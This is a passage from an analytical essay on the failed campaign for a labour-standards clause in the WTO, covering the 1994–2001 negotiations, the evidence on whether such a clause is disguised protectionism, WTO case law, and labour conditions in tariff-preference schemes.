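Ministers signed the Uruguay Round agreements at Marrakesh in April 1994. According to the ICFTU, which campaigned for a workers' rights clause, at least 20 governments spoke there in favour of discussing one, ten were interested but doubted that the WTO was the right place, and 22 spoke against. About 125 countries had taken part in the Round, so most governments did not take a clear position. Ministers issued no declaration on the subject. The chairman only noted, in non-binding closing remarks, that some ministers had asked the WTO to examine the relationship between trade and labour standards.

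The US law implementing the agreements called for a WTO working party on workers' rights. On 15 May 1996 the United States circulated a "non-paper", a document that lets a government try out an idea without formally proposing it. Raghavan (1996) reports its terms in *South Countries Oppose Social Clause at WTO*.

The United States wanted ministers to issue a statement on core labour standards at the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore that December. The statement would create no new or enforceable rights or obligations, but ministers would pledge in it to avoid protectionism and respect legitimate comparative advantage. A working party would then look for links between WTO rules and the standards, review the ILO's work, and report to a later conference. Washington thought that keeping to core standards would calm fears of an argument about wage differences.

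In a separate and even softer non-paper, Norway proposed a "non-confrontational dialogue" in the WTO on how to help countries raise their standards gradually. Norway recognised the importance of avoiding unilateral trade measures and hoped the discussion would dispel the belief that low standards help exports.

Neither government asked for anything like the unions' clause, and neither proposed a list of binding duties, a deadline for compliance or sanctions. But the American paper left room for WTO action by proposing that ministers at the later conference consider how the WTO could help to promote the standards and "define modalities for such action". Opponents paid more attention to this than to the assurances.

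Other WTO members responded to the proposals on 20 June 1996, at an informal meeting of heads of delegation in Geneva. The ASEAN countries, Pakistan, India, Brazil and Argentina were among those opposed. Uruguay and Tunisia did not support the proposals either, but the Americans and Norwegians complimented the two countries on their "understanding". The European Communities were undecided. Japan was ready to accept a declaration in Singapore, but not a working party.

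Raghavan edited a Geneva news bulletin sympathetic to developing countries and relied on unnamed diplomats, so he is a better guide to the opponents' reasoning than to anyone else's. One diplomat told the sponsors that if the declaration would affect trade rules, it was the social clause that developing countries had already refused, and that if it was only an exhortation, there was no need for it at the WTO because governments could make it at the ILO.

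American officials were saying that they needed a declaration to satisfy Congress in an election year. Another diplomat predicted that in a year or two they would return to say that Congress wanted to know how members were carrying it out, and that the WTO had to act or the administration might be forced into unilateral measures. Opponents saw a precedent in the declaration on cooperation between the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank, which ministers had adopted at Marrakesh. One official complained that it was now becoming a means of examining developing countries' domestic policies. The Americans had offered the Marrakesh declaration as the model for their own.

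### Singapore, December 1996

The WTO's Director-General, Renato Ruggiero, brought a draft declaration to Singapore that still contained the disputed subjects, including labour standards and three other "new issues": investment, competition policy and government procurement. Opponents had wanted him to leave out everything on which there was no consensus. The draft treated labour more cautiously than the other three issues, proposing future work on them but mentioning labour only in a general statement near the beginning. Ministers had to decide whether to keep that statement and how to word it.

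According to Martin Khor's *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin*, most of the real bargaining took place in closed groups of 20 to 30 countries while other ministers read speeches to a nearly empty hall. Khor directed the Third World Network, which campaigned against the new issues. The United States and France pressed for stronger language on labour. In her speech, the acting US Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky, asked for "a modest work programme" to answer workers' fears about trade, according to the WTO's *Success in Singapore* (1997). Most developing countries opposed her, and so did some rich ones. Khor names the United Kingdom and Australia, and Panagariya's *Trade-Labour Link* adds Germany and Switzerland. Panagariya attributes the rich countries' opposition to the merits of the case against her proposal, but he is a trade economist who shares that view, and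 the governments may have had other reasons.

The opponents agreed that the WTO should do no work on labour standards, but disagreed about tactics. Some wanted no mention of labour in the Declaration, because it might give the United States an opening later. At most, they would have accepted a passage in the chairman's closing statement, which binds members less. Others thought a carefully worded paragraph was safer than silence, because it would settle the WTO's position permanently. Malaysia's trade minister, Rafidah Aziz, agreed and persuaded other developing countries to accept the paragraph. This was a surprise, because Malaysia had been one of the toughest opponents of all the new issues.

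The ministers adopted the paragraph on 13 December 1996, as paragraph 4 of the Singapore Declaration. It has five elements:

- They renewed their commitment to observe core labour standards.
- They named the ILO as "the competent body to set and deal with these standards", and supported its work in promoting them.
- They stated their belief that trade and the growth it brings help to promote the standards.
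- They rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes, and agreed that the comparative advantage of low-wage developing countries "must in no way be put into question".
- They noted that the WTO and ILO secretariats would continue their existing collaboration.

The conference set up no working party. Its chairman, Singapore's trade minister Yeo Cheow Tong, went further in his closing remarks, saying that the paragraph did not put trade and labour standards on the WTO's agenda and that "there is no authorization in the text for any new work". Rafidah told reporters there would be "no discussions, no continuing work, nothing".

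The other side read the outcome differently. Barshefsky said that Yeo had described his statement as his own, so only the Declaration was binding. She also pointed to the collaboration between the two secretariats. France's trade minister, Yves Galland, said the debate would "never go away". The ICFTU, which had failed to get its clause, welcomed the first commitment to core labour standards by trade ministers. They had supporters at home to satisfy, but the text also left room for their reading, because "existing collaboration" could mean almost nothing or could be the start of something larger.

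Panagariya reports that Brazil, Egypt, India and Malaysia dropped their opposition to a working party on investment in return for leaving labour to the ILO. Khor describes no direct exchange. In his account, resistance to all the new issues weakened in the first days, when Malaysia began to suggest changes to the drafts and other countries then also turned to limiting the damage. The Declaration is consistent with either version. In paragraph 20, ministers set up a working group on trade and investment, but made any future negotiations on investment rules conditional on "an explicit consensus decision". They also set up groups on competition policy and government procurement, which left labour as the only disputed new issue without a group.

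This outcome suited the European Union's negotiator, Sir Leon Brittan, who had campaigned for two years for an investment agreement and called investment the WTO's "top priority" for the years ahead. Barshefsky had obtained an agreement by 28 members to abolish tariffs on computer products. Both negotiators had gained something that their exporters valued more than a study of labour standards.

### Seattle 1999 and Doha 2001

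For two years no government challenged the understanding reached in Singapore. Presidents Clinton and Mandela both supported labour standards at the WTO's second ministerial conference, in Geneva in May 1998, but Clinton asked only that the WTO and the ILO work together. In January 1999 the United States proposed that the WTO begin a work programme on trade and labour. It made a second proposal in July and formally requested a working party in early November.

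At first Washington presented the working party as a place to discuss how labour standards affect trade and development. Then, during the ministerial conference in Seattle, Clinton told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* that he favoured a system in which "sanctions would come for violating any provision of a trade agreement" (quoted in Rao, *Social Clauses*, 1999). He also said that Americans should not buy from countries that break child labour norms. Panagariya describes a three-step plan in which the working party would define core labour standards, governments would put them into every trade agreement, and breaches would lead to sanctions.

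In 1996 opponents had needed to argue that a harmless-looking study would lead to sanctions, but now the American president had said so himself. Panagariya writes that the remark instantly united the major developing countries and "sealed the fate" of the conference. Delegations threatened to veto any deal that mentioned labour standards. Outside, 30,000 to 40,000 people were demonstrating, many in favour of linking trade to labour rights, and some diplomats suspected the US administration of encouraging them.

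The conference ended without agreement. Panagariya probably gives labour too much of the blame, since governments also disagreed sharply about other matters, notably farm subsidies. But the remark certainly left the United States without its working party, and made it harder for any later American government to claim that such a body would only study the issue.

At the next conference, in Doha in November 2001, ministers reaffirmed the Singapore Declaration on labour standards and took note of the ILO's work on "the social dimension of globalization". According to the WTO, members reaffirmed the declaration without specific discussion, and none of its councils or committees works on the subject. The new round of trade negotiations they launched in Doha did not include labour standards.

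### Why the opponents prevailed

The social clause failed mainly because the WTO decides by consensus. The 22 governments that spoke against a clause at Marrakesh were a small share of the membership, but even a few of them could have blocked a working party.

WTO members can vote if consensus fails, but a vote would hardly have helped. As ITCILO explains, two-thirds of members can amend a WTO agreement, but an amendment takes effect only for the members that accept it. Even if the United States had won a vote on a social clause, India and Malaysia could have declined to accept it. The clause would then have bound mainly the countries that needed it least, much like an ILO Convention.

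WTO negotiators also settle many subjects in one package, which allowed developing countries to bargain even though they had little to offer in a discussion about labour alone. In Singapore they could concede a working group on investment, which the European Union badly wanted, though many of them disliked it almost as much as a labour group. In Seattle they could withhold their consent from the whole conference. This bargaining works only if the sponsors of a labour clause want something else more.

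Divisions among industrial countries also helped the opponents. Because Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Australia opposed its request, the United States could not present it as the common position of rich countries, and the opponents could deny that they were simply defending poor countries' abuses.

Finally, opponents could say that labour standards belonged in the ILO. This let them truthfully claim to support workers' rights, at least formally, with little risk to themselves, since the ILO had no trade sanctions to impose. ITCILO answered that the WTO already had an agreement on intellectual property, even though a separate UN agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization, specialises in that subject. But governments had included intellectual property because enough of them wanted to, or had accepted it as part of a package, and the sponsors of a labour clause never put together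 a package that the opponents would accept.

After trade ministers had assigned responsibility for labour standards to the ILO, its Director-General, Michel Hansenne, was by June 1997 proposing what became the 1998 Declaration. *ILO fights for new labour standards* (Saunders, 1997) describes the proposal as one of the new options coming from opponents of the clause. The ICFTU welcomed the Declaration as historic but did not regard it as a substitute for the clause, and its 17th World Congress reaffirmed the goal of a workers' rights clause in the WTO.

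## The charge of disguised protectionism and the evidence on it

Under the WTO's consensus rule, developing countries could have blocked the social clause even if their charge against it was wrong. Several economists agreed with the charge and argued it more carefully than the diplomats did, notably Jagdish Bhagwati, T. N. Srinivasan and Panagariya, whose essay updates Bhagwati's. Their case has five premises:

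1. The demand for a clause comes from industries and unions that compete with imports.
2. A clause would take away poor countries' advantage in cheap labour.
3. The sponsors chose standards that rich states already meet.
4. Trade sanctions hurt the workers whom the sponsors say they want to help.
5. Labour standards belong to the ILO.

The first premise is about motive, while the others are about what a clause would do and who should run it. Someone could accept one and reject the rest.

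### Industries and unions in rich countries

Panagariya sees the clause as a new version of an old complaint by unions in rich countries that their members cannot compete fairly with "pauper labour" abroad. Economists treat this as a textbook fallacy, because pay tends to follow productivity. If a worker in Ohio earns ten times as much as one in Dhaka but sews ten times as many shirts, the labour in each shirt costs the same. Rich countries lose the industries where their productivity lead is smaller than the wage gap, and they keep the others.

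Producers in developed countries blamed imports from poor countries for the loss of about two million textile jobs there in the 1970s, but Rao finds that machines displaced far more workers than imports did, and that most of the competing imports came from other rich countries. In 1991, 80 per cent of European textile and garment exports went to other European countries. Rao thinks producers singled out developing countries because those countries were less able to retaliate than, say, the United States.

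But some of the goods in the debate have no rich-country producers to protect. Chau and Kanbur (2001), in *The Race to the Bottom, From the Bottom*, quote an example from the economist Kaushik Basu. Pakistan, China, Indonesia, India and Thailand supplied 96.9 per cent of US soccer ball imports, and the United States made none. If it shut out Pakistani balls, the orders would go to another developing country rather than to American factories.

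Some of the demand for a social clause came from outside the rich countries. In *Racing to the bottom*, Chan and Ross describe a range of opinion on the clause among labour movements in the global South. At a seminar described by ITCILO, unions from developing countries complained that governments were competing for foreign investment by suppressing labour rights, and so undermining countries that tried to respect those rights.

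Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, gives a reason to think the moral concern is sincere. An American company that needs cheaper components could buy them from a sweatshop in Honduras, or it could open one on the US side of the Mexican border and staff it with Honduran migrants on the same pay and in the same conditions. Most economists accept the first and would forbid the second, while the general public objects to both. Rodrik thinks the public is more consistent.

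Panagariya replies that the two cases differ because an American company pays for decent conditions if the United States insists on them at the border, while Hondurans pay for sanctions on Honduras. He argues that a consistent public would offer Honduras the money to improve its factories. He adds that economists who oppose sanctions do not approve of sweatshops, but expect sanctions to leave the workers with something worse.

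This reply is a strong argument against sanctions, but it no longer depends on the sponsors' motives. It would be much weaker if the importing country paid for the improvement. The claim about motives is partly true, since unions in rich countries plainly did want less low-wage competition. But self-interested people can back a rule that also helps foreign workers, so the charge has to be based on the rule's effects.

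### The advantage in cheap labour

Poor countries have a comparative advantage in cheap labour, and rich countries in capital and technology. Panagariya imagines polling people in New Delhi on whether rich countries' superior technology is an unfair advantage. He expects that nearly all would say yes and would want WTO rules to make rich countries share it cheaply. He thinks a rule against cheap labour makes no more sense than such a rule on technology. Srinivasan likewise held that differences in labour standards between countries are legitimate and do not weaken the case for free trade.

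The charge of protectionism would be hard to answer if the clause had set wages. The unions' draft did not, and they replied that core standards cost little. Child labour ought to be the difficult case for that claim, because children earn less than adults. ITCILO cites ILO studies in India, which estimated that employing children saved less than 5 per cent of the final price of bangles and between 5 and 10 per cent for carpets. Loom owners are often poor contractors with thin margins, so they have a reason to seek even this saving, but a small levy on buyers could replace it.

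The OECD examined whether low standards help exports. The OECD's *Trade and Labour Standards* (1996), a draft for two of its committees, rated over 70 countries on freedom of association and compared the ratings with their economic performance. It reported that:

- countries with low standards did not export better than countries with high standards
- real wages did not grow faster or slower according to how well a country observed union rights
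- high-standard countries supplied a large share of US textile imports, where competition from low-standard countries should be fiercest
- on average, the price of those textile imports was unrelated to how well the exporting country enforced child-labour standards

The OECD concluded that developing countries were wrong to fear core standards. But it recorded a few cases in which governments seemed to deny workers their rights in order to attract investment to export-processing zones, where factories import materials and export the finished goods duty-free. It expected the gains to be short-lived.

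These findings rest almost entirely on data about union rights, because the OECD could find little beyond anecdotes on forced labour, child labour and discrimination. A simple comparison between countries can also miss an effect, since a government that suppresses unions may export little for other reasons, such as running bad ports or scaring off investors. Theory is inconclusive too, because unions can raise productivity but, as the OECD accepted, can also push wages above the market level. The case is clearer for discrimination, because keeping women out of skilled work wastes their ability. VoxEU's *Are developing countries engaging in “social dumping”?* reports a finding by Will Martin and Keith Maskus that low standards of this kind tend to make exports less competitive.

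Four years later, the OECD's *International Trade and Core Labour Standards* (2000) reviewed newer research and upheld the finding on exports. A few studies had found that countries with weaker standards traded more successfully. The OECD set them aside because they covered labour standards in general, and core and non-core standards often have opposite economic effects. It also found that countries that do not respect core standards received a very small share of world investment, "with the notable exception of China".

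The OECD's distinction is reasonable, but it limits what the evidence can show today. The ILO added health and safety to the core standards only in 2022, long after these studies. Machine guards and ventilation in dye works cost money in a way that a ban on discrimination does not, so the OECD's finding doesn't automatically apply to the expanded core.

Unions that called weak core standards unfair competition and governments that feared losing their advantage both assumed that violating those standards makes exports much cheaper. If the OECD is right about the original four standards, both were wrong, and a floor takes little from poor countries and gives little protection to rich ones. Any protection would come mainly from the sanctions, because an American shirt maker gains when the United States puts a tariff on Bangladeshi shirts, whether or not Bangladesh's unions are free.

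Rao criticises the clause's sponsors, but he also argues that factory owners in poor countries keep much of the comparative advantage while workers bear the burden. He adds that the appeal to comparative advantage could justify resisting any pay rise. A government that makes this appeal on behalf of "the nation" may be representing its exporters' interests.

### Which standards the sponsors chose

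Panagariya complains that rich countries put on the agenda only issues on which developing countries would be defendants. The agenda included child labour and union rights in export zones, but not sweatshops in the American clothing industry, the treatment of migrant workers, or American laws that weaken the right to strike by letting employers hire replacements. When he wrote, less than 14 per cent of the US workforce belonged to a union. He quotes Rakesh Mohan, another Indian economist, who asked whether Latin American countries should be able to restrict American exports because the United States enforces its drug laws badly.

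The United States also gave critics reason to expect the list to grow. Its 1987 request to the GATT covered "minimum standards in respect of conditions of work" as well as union rights, forced labour and child labour. In 1990 the United States dropped both child labour and working conditions. But Congress's 1994 order that the administration seek a WTO working party used the definition of workers' rights in the Trade Act of 1974, which includes acceptable minimum wages and hours. So when Panagariya cites the minimum wage as evidence of protectionism, he is wrong about the unions' draft but has a point about American law.

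Taken literally, though, the premise that rich states already met the standards is false for the United States, the clause's most important sponsor, which had left most of the core Conventions unratified. According to Rao, it told the ILO that it could not ratify the 1930 Convention on forced labour because American prisons contract out work to private firms, and that it could not ratify the Convention on freedom of association without changing its law. A clause that applied the ILO's texts evenly would have subjected American practices to the same review as Indian ones.

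The unions could therefore answer that their list was not written to suit the United States. Their draft required a periodic review of every country. The opponents doubted that anybody would impose sanctions on the United States after a bad review, and the record supported them. Rao points out that Washington kept up a blockade of Cuba in the name of human rights while giving China normal trading terms, and that nobody in Europe or the United States proposed to refuse oil from Gulf states that had almost no unions.

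### Bangladesh and the dismissed children

Panagariya argues that sanctions cannot reach most of the workers who need help. He writes that only about 5 per cent of the world's working children were employed in export industries, so exporters could put adults in those jobs and move the children to producing goods for the domestic market. The country would then pass inspection with as many children at work as before. If it did not comply, sanctions would reduce its trade without helping the children. He also cites the economic principle that a government should correct a problem at its source. The source of child labour is usually family poverty or a lack of schools, and a tariff changes neither directly.

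Bangladesh is the standard example. In 1990 the main American union federation asked the US government to withdraw the country's tariff preferences, citing child labour in its garment factories. Senator Tom Harkin introduced the Child Labor Deterrence Act in 1992 and again in 1993 to ban imports made by children. Congress never passed the bill, but it frightened factory owners in Dhaka, who dismissed their child workers in 1993. Panagariya says they dismissed everyone under 16.

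UNICEF later estimated that about 50,000 children were dismissed, but there is no reliable count from before the dismissals to check this against. The evidence on what happened to the children next is weaker. Panagariya relies on a newspaper article by Jeremy Seabrook, who cited anecdotal evidence that many ended up in workshops that did not export, or as street vendors or prostitutes. Follow-up visits by UNICEF and others found similar cases, which show that some children moved to worse work but not what share did. Nobody interviewed a representative group before the dismissals and then traced the same children afterwards, so it is also unknown how many went to school, stayed at home or found work in another factory.

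In July 1995 the garment employers' association, the ILO and UNICEF agreed that factories would stop dismissing children before they had school places, and that children who moved from work to school would receive stipends. A survey that year found a little over 10,000 children still in the factories. The same American pressure thus led first to sudden dismissals and then to a programme that provided schooling and stipends, although it came too late for most of the children dismissed in 1993.

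Research that the OECD reviewed in 2000 gives reason to expect that a ban on child labour will have different effects in different countries. Where workers are fairly productive, a ban can raise adult wages enough that families no longer need their children's earnings. In a very poor country, adult wages do not rise enough, and a ban may leave families worse off. Experience in Brazil and Mexico suggested that paying families to keep children in school was likely to work better than trade measures.

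Kimberly Ann Elliott and Richard Freeman defended labour standards in their 2003 book *Can Labor Standards Improve under Globalization?*, but accepted that sanctions can do harm. They argued that consumers will pay somewhat more for goods made in decent conditions, and that open trade and core standards can support each other. On that view, trade pressure helps if the exporting country can keep selling once it improves. Bangladesh shows the danger of sudden pressure without help, but is weaker evidence against the gradual procedure in the unions' draft.

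### Whether labour belongs to the ILO

Panagariya's case for leaving labour to the ILO starts from Jan Tinbergen's result that a government normally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has goals. A social clause would use one instrument, market access, to pursue both freer trade and better labour conditions, so when the two conflict, one has to give way. In 1999 a group of intellectuals and NGOs from developing countries used the same reasoning in a joint statement against linking trade to labour standards, and proposed that the WTO handle trade and the ILO handle labour.

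The WTO's agreement on intellectual property does not fit this division. Panagariya quotes the labour scholar Elaine Bernard, who noted that the WTO can punish a regime for using children to make pirated CDs but not for using children in sweatshops. He agrees that this is inconsistent and would fix it by taking intellectual property out of the WTO, or at least weakening its enforcement there. No government had much prospect of achieving that, so the inconsistency remained.

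Bhagwati suggested a joint expert group of the ILO and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, to examine abuses in both rich and poor countries. Elliott and Freeman also wanted the ILO to lead, but they thought it needed strengthening and that trade measures should remain available for the worst abuses connected with exports. Critics have good reason to doubt the sincerity of a government that prefers the ILO but resists strengthening it.

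### A floor between two exporters

The dispute has so far been between rich importers and poor exporters. But poor exporters also compete with each other, and a floor can help them. Suppose countries A and B sell similar shirts to the same rich buyers, and each chooses a high or a low labour standard. The payoffs below, with A's first, are each country's overall benefit, the sum of its workers' conditions and its export earnings.

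| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A chooses low** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B chooses high, A gets 10 from the high standard and 12 from the low one, because A takes B's customers. If B chooses low, A gets 6 from the high standard and 8 from the low one. So A chooses low whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 8 each, although each would get 10 if both chose high.

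A floor that binds both countries rules out the low standard and gives each 10, a gain of 2, so neither has reason to call it protectionism. But a country that secretly returned to the low standard would get 12 instead of 10. A penalty worth more than 2 removes the incentive to cheat, and both countries would be wise to agree to it in advance.

Now suppose that B is poorer and that meeting the high standard costs it 3 more than before, perhaps because it has fewer inspectors or its factories need more rebuilding. This lowers B's payoff by 3 in every outcome where it chooses the high standard.

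| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high** | 10, 7 | 6, 12 |
| **A chooses low** | 12, 3 | 8, 8 |

Without a floor, both still choose low and each get 8. With one, A gets 10 and B gets 7, so B is now right to oppose the floor, even though the total rises from 16 to 17. A could pay B 1.5, which would leave each with 8.5, more than either gets without a floor. If B's extra cost were above 4, the total would fall below 16, and no payment from A could leave them both better off. Only an outsider who valued the higher standard, such as a rich importing country, could then make up the loss.

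The poorer country, B, also needs the larger penalty to deter it from cheating. Cheating under the floor would raise B's payoff from 7 to 12, so the penalty must exceed 5. A clause that imposed heavy sanctions but provided no money would put the most pressure on the country that gains least from it.

Chau and Kanbur work this out in a fuller model, with two large exporters and many small ones selling to the rich North. A high standard benefits workers but raises costs, so a country that adopts it exports less. Small exporters always choose low standards, because each wants more sales and is too small to affect the world price. A large exporter that cuts its standard and exports more drives down the price of its own exports, so the larger it is, the more likely it is to keep a high standard.

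Whether the large exporters then race each other to the bottom depends on how Northern buyers respond to prices. Depending on the demand curve, one country's high standard can make the other more or less willing to adopt one. Chau and Kanbur say that only data on each product can settle which effect applies. They also find that two large exporters are more likely to benefit from agreeing on high standards if their market shares are similar. A very large exporter with a small rival already behaves rather like a monopolist, so it has little to gain from a deal.

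A fixed Northern tariff makes extra sales less profitable, so it weakens exporters' incentive to undercut one another and can support high standards. But if the North can adjust its tariff after exporters choose their standards, the effect reverses. High standards reduce supply and raise the price, and the North then raises its tariff to capture that gain. Exporters foresee this and are more likely to keep standards low. Chau and Kanbur regard the second case as more realistic and conclude that Northern protectionism undermines Southern standards. An agreement on standards would therefore work better if importing countries also promised not to raise tariffs on countries that comply.

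Bagwell and Staiger (2001), in *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions*, offer an alternative to a social clause. They argue that WTO rules can already deal with most of the problem if they focus on the market access governments have promised each other, and would need only modest changes giving governments more freedom.

Suppose a country imports 100,000 tonnes of steel and then tightens labour rules in its own steel industry. Its mills' costs rise, and imports grow to 120,000 tonnes. Under their approach, the country could raise its tariff until imports fell back to 100,000. Foreign mills would keep the sales their governments had bargained for, and the country could improve working conditions without its steel industry losing sales to imports. A government that instead weakened its labour rules to squeeze out imports would be taking back access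 it had promised, and its partners could demand compensation.

This removes a government's fear that raising its own standards will let in more imports, without requiring anybody to judge foreign labour laws. It does much less for A and B, which compete in a third country where neither controls the tariff. It also does nothing for a union organiser jailed abroad, so those who want a social clause for human-rights reasons would still want one.

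### Whether states follow each other down

The example assumes that low standards in one country tempt others to follow. Panagariya doubted this, arguing that governments set labour laws for domestic reasons and compete for investors with tax breaks, land and cheap electricity instead. Some of India's labour laws were so demanding that, in his view, many firms survived only because high tariffs protected them.

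Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fall elsewhere, a country's own standards tend to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati 2011), the earlier version, explains the method more clearly and covers 148 countries from 1985 to 2002. It uses an index of 37 types of violation of union rights, such as bans on strikes or attacks on organisers. For each country and year, Davies and Vadlamannati calculated the average score of all the others, giving larger economies more weight because a government probably watches them more closely. They estimated how far that average predicted the country's own score,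 after allowing for income, trade and other influences. A fall of one standard deviation elsewhere, a fairly large change, was associated with a fall of 3.8 per cent in the country's own standards. A government can compete by failing to enforce good labour laws without repealing them.

A link between countries' labour standards could also raise them together, since workers who see better conditions abroad may demand them at home. Davies and Vadlamannati inferred a race to the bottom partly because scores were falling over the period.

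Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, thought that inference was premature. They counted only cases where competitors' standards had got worse, and they measured competition more closely, by how similar two countries' exports were and how much each sold. On this measure, Cambodia responds to what China does in clothing more than China responds to Cambodia. They used two datasets, covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010.

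They found no race to the bottom. In the first set, the estimated effect of competitors' worsening practices was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. In the second it was −0.025, the opposite sign from what a race would produce, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found no "regulatory chill", in which governments hold back from improving until their competitors do. One version, using very broad product groups, showed a weak link, but they discount it because it treats makers of wood and steel as rivals.

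The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested only competition in exports. Im and McLaren (2021) studied globalisation more generally and found no significant effect on collective-bargaining rights. They found tentative signs that standards rise where a country's rivals for investment are nearby and fall where those rivals are far away, but all the effects were small.

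For core labour standards, the temptation to undercut is probably much weaker than the payoffs of 12 and 6 suggest, and it may show up mainly in lax enforcement. This weakens the economic case for a floor, but it also weakens the charge of protectionism, because a country that gains little by violating core standards gives up little by respecting them. All of these studies measure union rights, so they cannot show how governments would compete over a standard that costs much more to meet.

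### How WTO judges tell a genuine aim from a disguise

WTO judges have had to decide whether a trade restriction serves its stated aim or shields an industry. They avoid searching for motives because a parliament has hundreds of members with different reasons. In a 1996 case on Japanese liquor taxes, the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, held under the national-treatment rule that judges need not sort through those reasons and can look at how a measure is designed and what it does. In two cases under Article XX they took a similar approach, asking first whether the aim fits one of the article's listed grounds and then whether the government applied its measure fairly.

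The first case, US–Shrimp, was about sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. American law required trawlers to fit devices that let the turtles escape, and from 1996 the United States refused shrimp from any country it had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim of protecting turtles, which it considered an exhaustible natural resource, but faulted the way the United States pursued it. The United States demanded essentially its own programme from every country, whatever the local conditions. It refused shrimp caught with the required devices if the boat came from an uncertified country. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously negotiated with the four complainants. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and Asian countries about four months.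 Countries denied certification received no formal hearing or written reasons.

The judges found the discrimination arbitrary and unjustifiable, so they did not decide whether the ban was also a "disguised restriction". The United States kept its law but changed the guidelines. It began to accept programmes that protected turtles as effectively as its own, and it tried to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia brought another challenge and lost in 2001. Panagariya, who opposes linkage, also stresses that the WTO had upheld the American law and objected only to the way officials carried it out.

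In the second case, EC–Seal Products, Canada and Norway challenged the European Union's 2009 ban on seal products, which it had adopted because many Europeans found the hunts cruel. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, a ground that might also justify a forced-labour ban. But it objected to an exception for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous peoples. Seals suffer in those hunts too, and the EU could not explain how the exception fitted its concern for animal welfare. The criteria were also so vague that a commercial hunt might qualify. In practice Greenland's Inuit used the exception and Canada's Inuit did not, and the EU had done less to help Canada's Inuit use it.

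The EU rewrote the exception in 2015 and kept its ban on seal products. Protectionism was an unlikely motive, because the EU had very few sealers of its own. It still lost on the exception, because a well-meant measure can favour one foreign supplier over another. The same reasoning would count against a labour ban that exempted an ally, or that refused shirts from a decent factory because of how the country's government treated workers elsewhere.

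These rulings test consistency, so they can miss a careful protectionist. A government might pass if it targets an abuse found only in its competitors' factories, writes clear rules and applies them evenly, even if its motive is commercial. The rulings also cannot establish whether a measure helps the people it is meant to help.

### Four tests of the charge

The economists' dispute and the WTO cases suggest four questions to ask of any standard tied to market access. All four can be answered without knowing its sponsors' private motives.

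1. Who pays for compliance? An Indian NGO, CUTS, estimated that it would cost $12–18 billion a year to put all of India's working children in school, and Panagariya doubted that rich countries would pay even a small part of it. If the sponsor pays some of the cost, protectionism becomes a less likely explanation. Bhagwati proposed a cheap way to do this. Rich countries could make their own companies observe the same standards abroad as at home, so that the cost would fall first on those companies.

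2. Who gains if the target refuses to comply? A government that wants better conditions is disappointed by refusal, while a protected industry profits from it. With soccer balls, no American producer would have profited. With shirts, many would. Almost any tariff benefits somebody at home, so a domestic winner alone proves little. It counts for more if the winning industry drafted the standard, or if the penalty is much larger than compliance requires.

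3. Does the sponsor treat like cases alike? The comparison should include its own producers and its allies as well as its rivals. The United States would have struggled with this over the core Conventions, and it failed over the Asian shrimp fleets until it changed its guidelines.

4. Does compliance bring relief? Under the ICFTU's draft, a country that changed its practices would never have faced sanctions, and the revised shrimp rules let foreign fleets back in once they protected turtles. A tariff that stays after the abuse has ended protects somebody. The same question applies to the American tariffs of 2026 that are justified by forced labour.

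A measure can pass the last test and still do harm. Under Harkin's bill, a Dhaka factory could have kept exporting to the United States if it stopped employing children, which is why owners dismissed the children so quickly.

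## Labour conditions on trade outside the WTO

Although ministers kept labour standards out of the WTO, rich importing countries could still attach labour conditions to trade benefits they gave voluntarily, or write them into agreements with partners that wanted better access to their markets. The United States and the European Union did both. They dealt with one country at a time, so opponents could not combine to block them as they had in Singapore and Seattle.

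### Tariff preferences

Most rich countries charge lower tariffs on many goods from developing countries than on the same goods from elsewhere. In 1979 the GATT's members adopted the Enabling Clause, which exempts these preferences from the most-favoured-nation rule. No country is entitled to the preferences, so the importing country can withdraw them without owing compensation.

Congress added a labour condition to the American trade-preference scheme in 1984. To qualify, a country had to be "taking steps" to give its workers internationally recognised rights, and unions or human-rights groups could petition for a review of any country they thought was failing to do so. Over the next three decades the United States withdrew all or part of the preferences of more than a dozen countries, including Chile, Sudan, Pakistan and Belarus. Elliott, whose book with Freeman defended labour standards,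 studied the reviews and judged roughly half of them at least partly successful. Threatening to withdraw preferences probably worked better than withdrawing them, since a government that had already lost them had less reason to give way.

The pressure a country can exert by withdrawing trade preferences depends on their value, as the case of Bangladesh shows. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers, and two months later President Obama suspended Bangladesh's preferences. But the American scheme excluded most clothing, so the suspension affected less than 1 per cent of Bangladesh's exports to the United States. The European Union admitted Bangladeshi clothing duty-free, so withdrawing its preferences could have done far more damage. It kept them in place and negotiated a plan with Bangladesh and the ILO on building safety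 and union rights. Bangladesh amended its labour law that July but left much undone, as its continuing case at the ILO shows. Congress let the American scheme lapse at the end of 2020.

The EU has withdrawn trade preferences over labour rights less often. It withdrew Myanmar's in 1997 over forced labour and Belarus's in 2007 over the suppression of unions. It restored Myanmar's in 2013, after the ILO had lifted most of its own measures, so the ILO's judgment had an effect on trade that Article 33 could not produce alone. Belarus accepted the loss and later dissolved its independent unions.

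Through its GSP+ scheme, the EU also removes the tariff on about two-thirds of product categories for vulnerable developing countries that ratify and apply 27 international conventions, including the ILO's core ones. El Salvador had long resisted Conventions 87 and 98, but ratified both in 2006 to keep these benefits.

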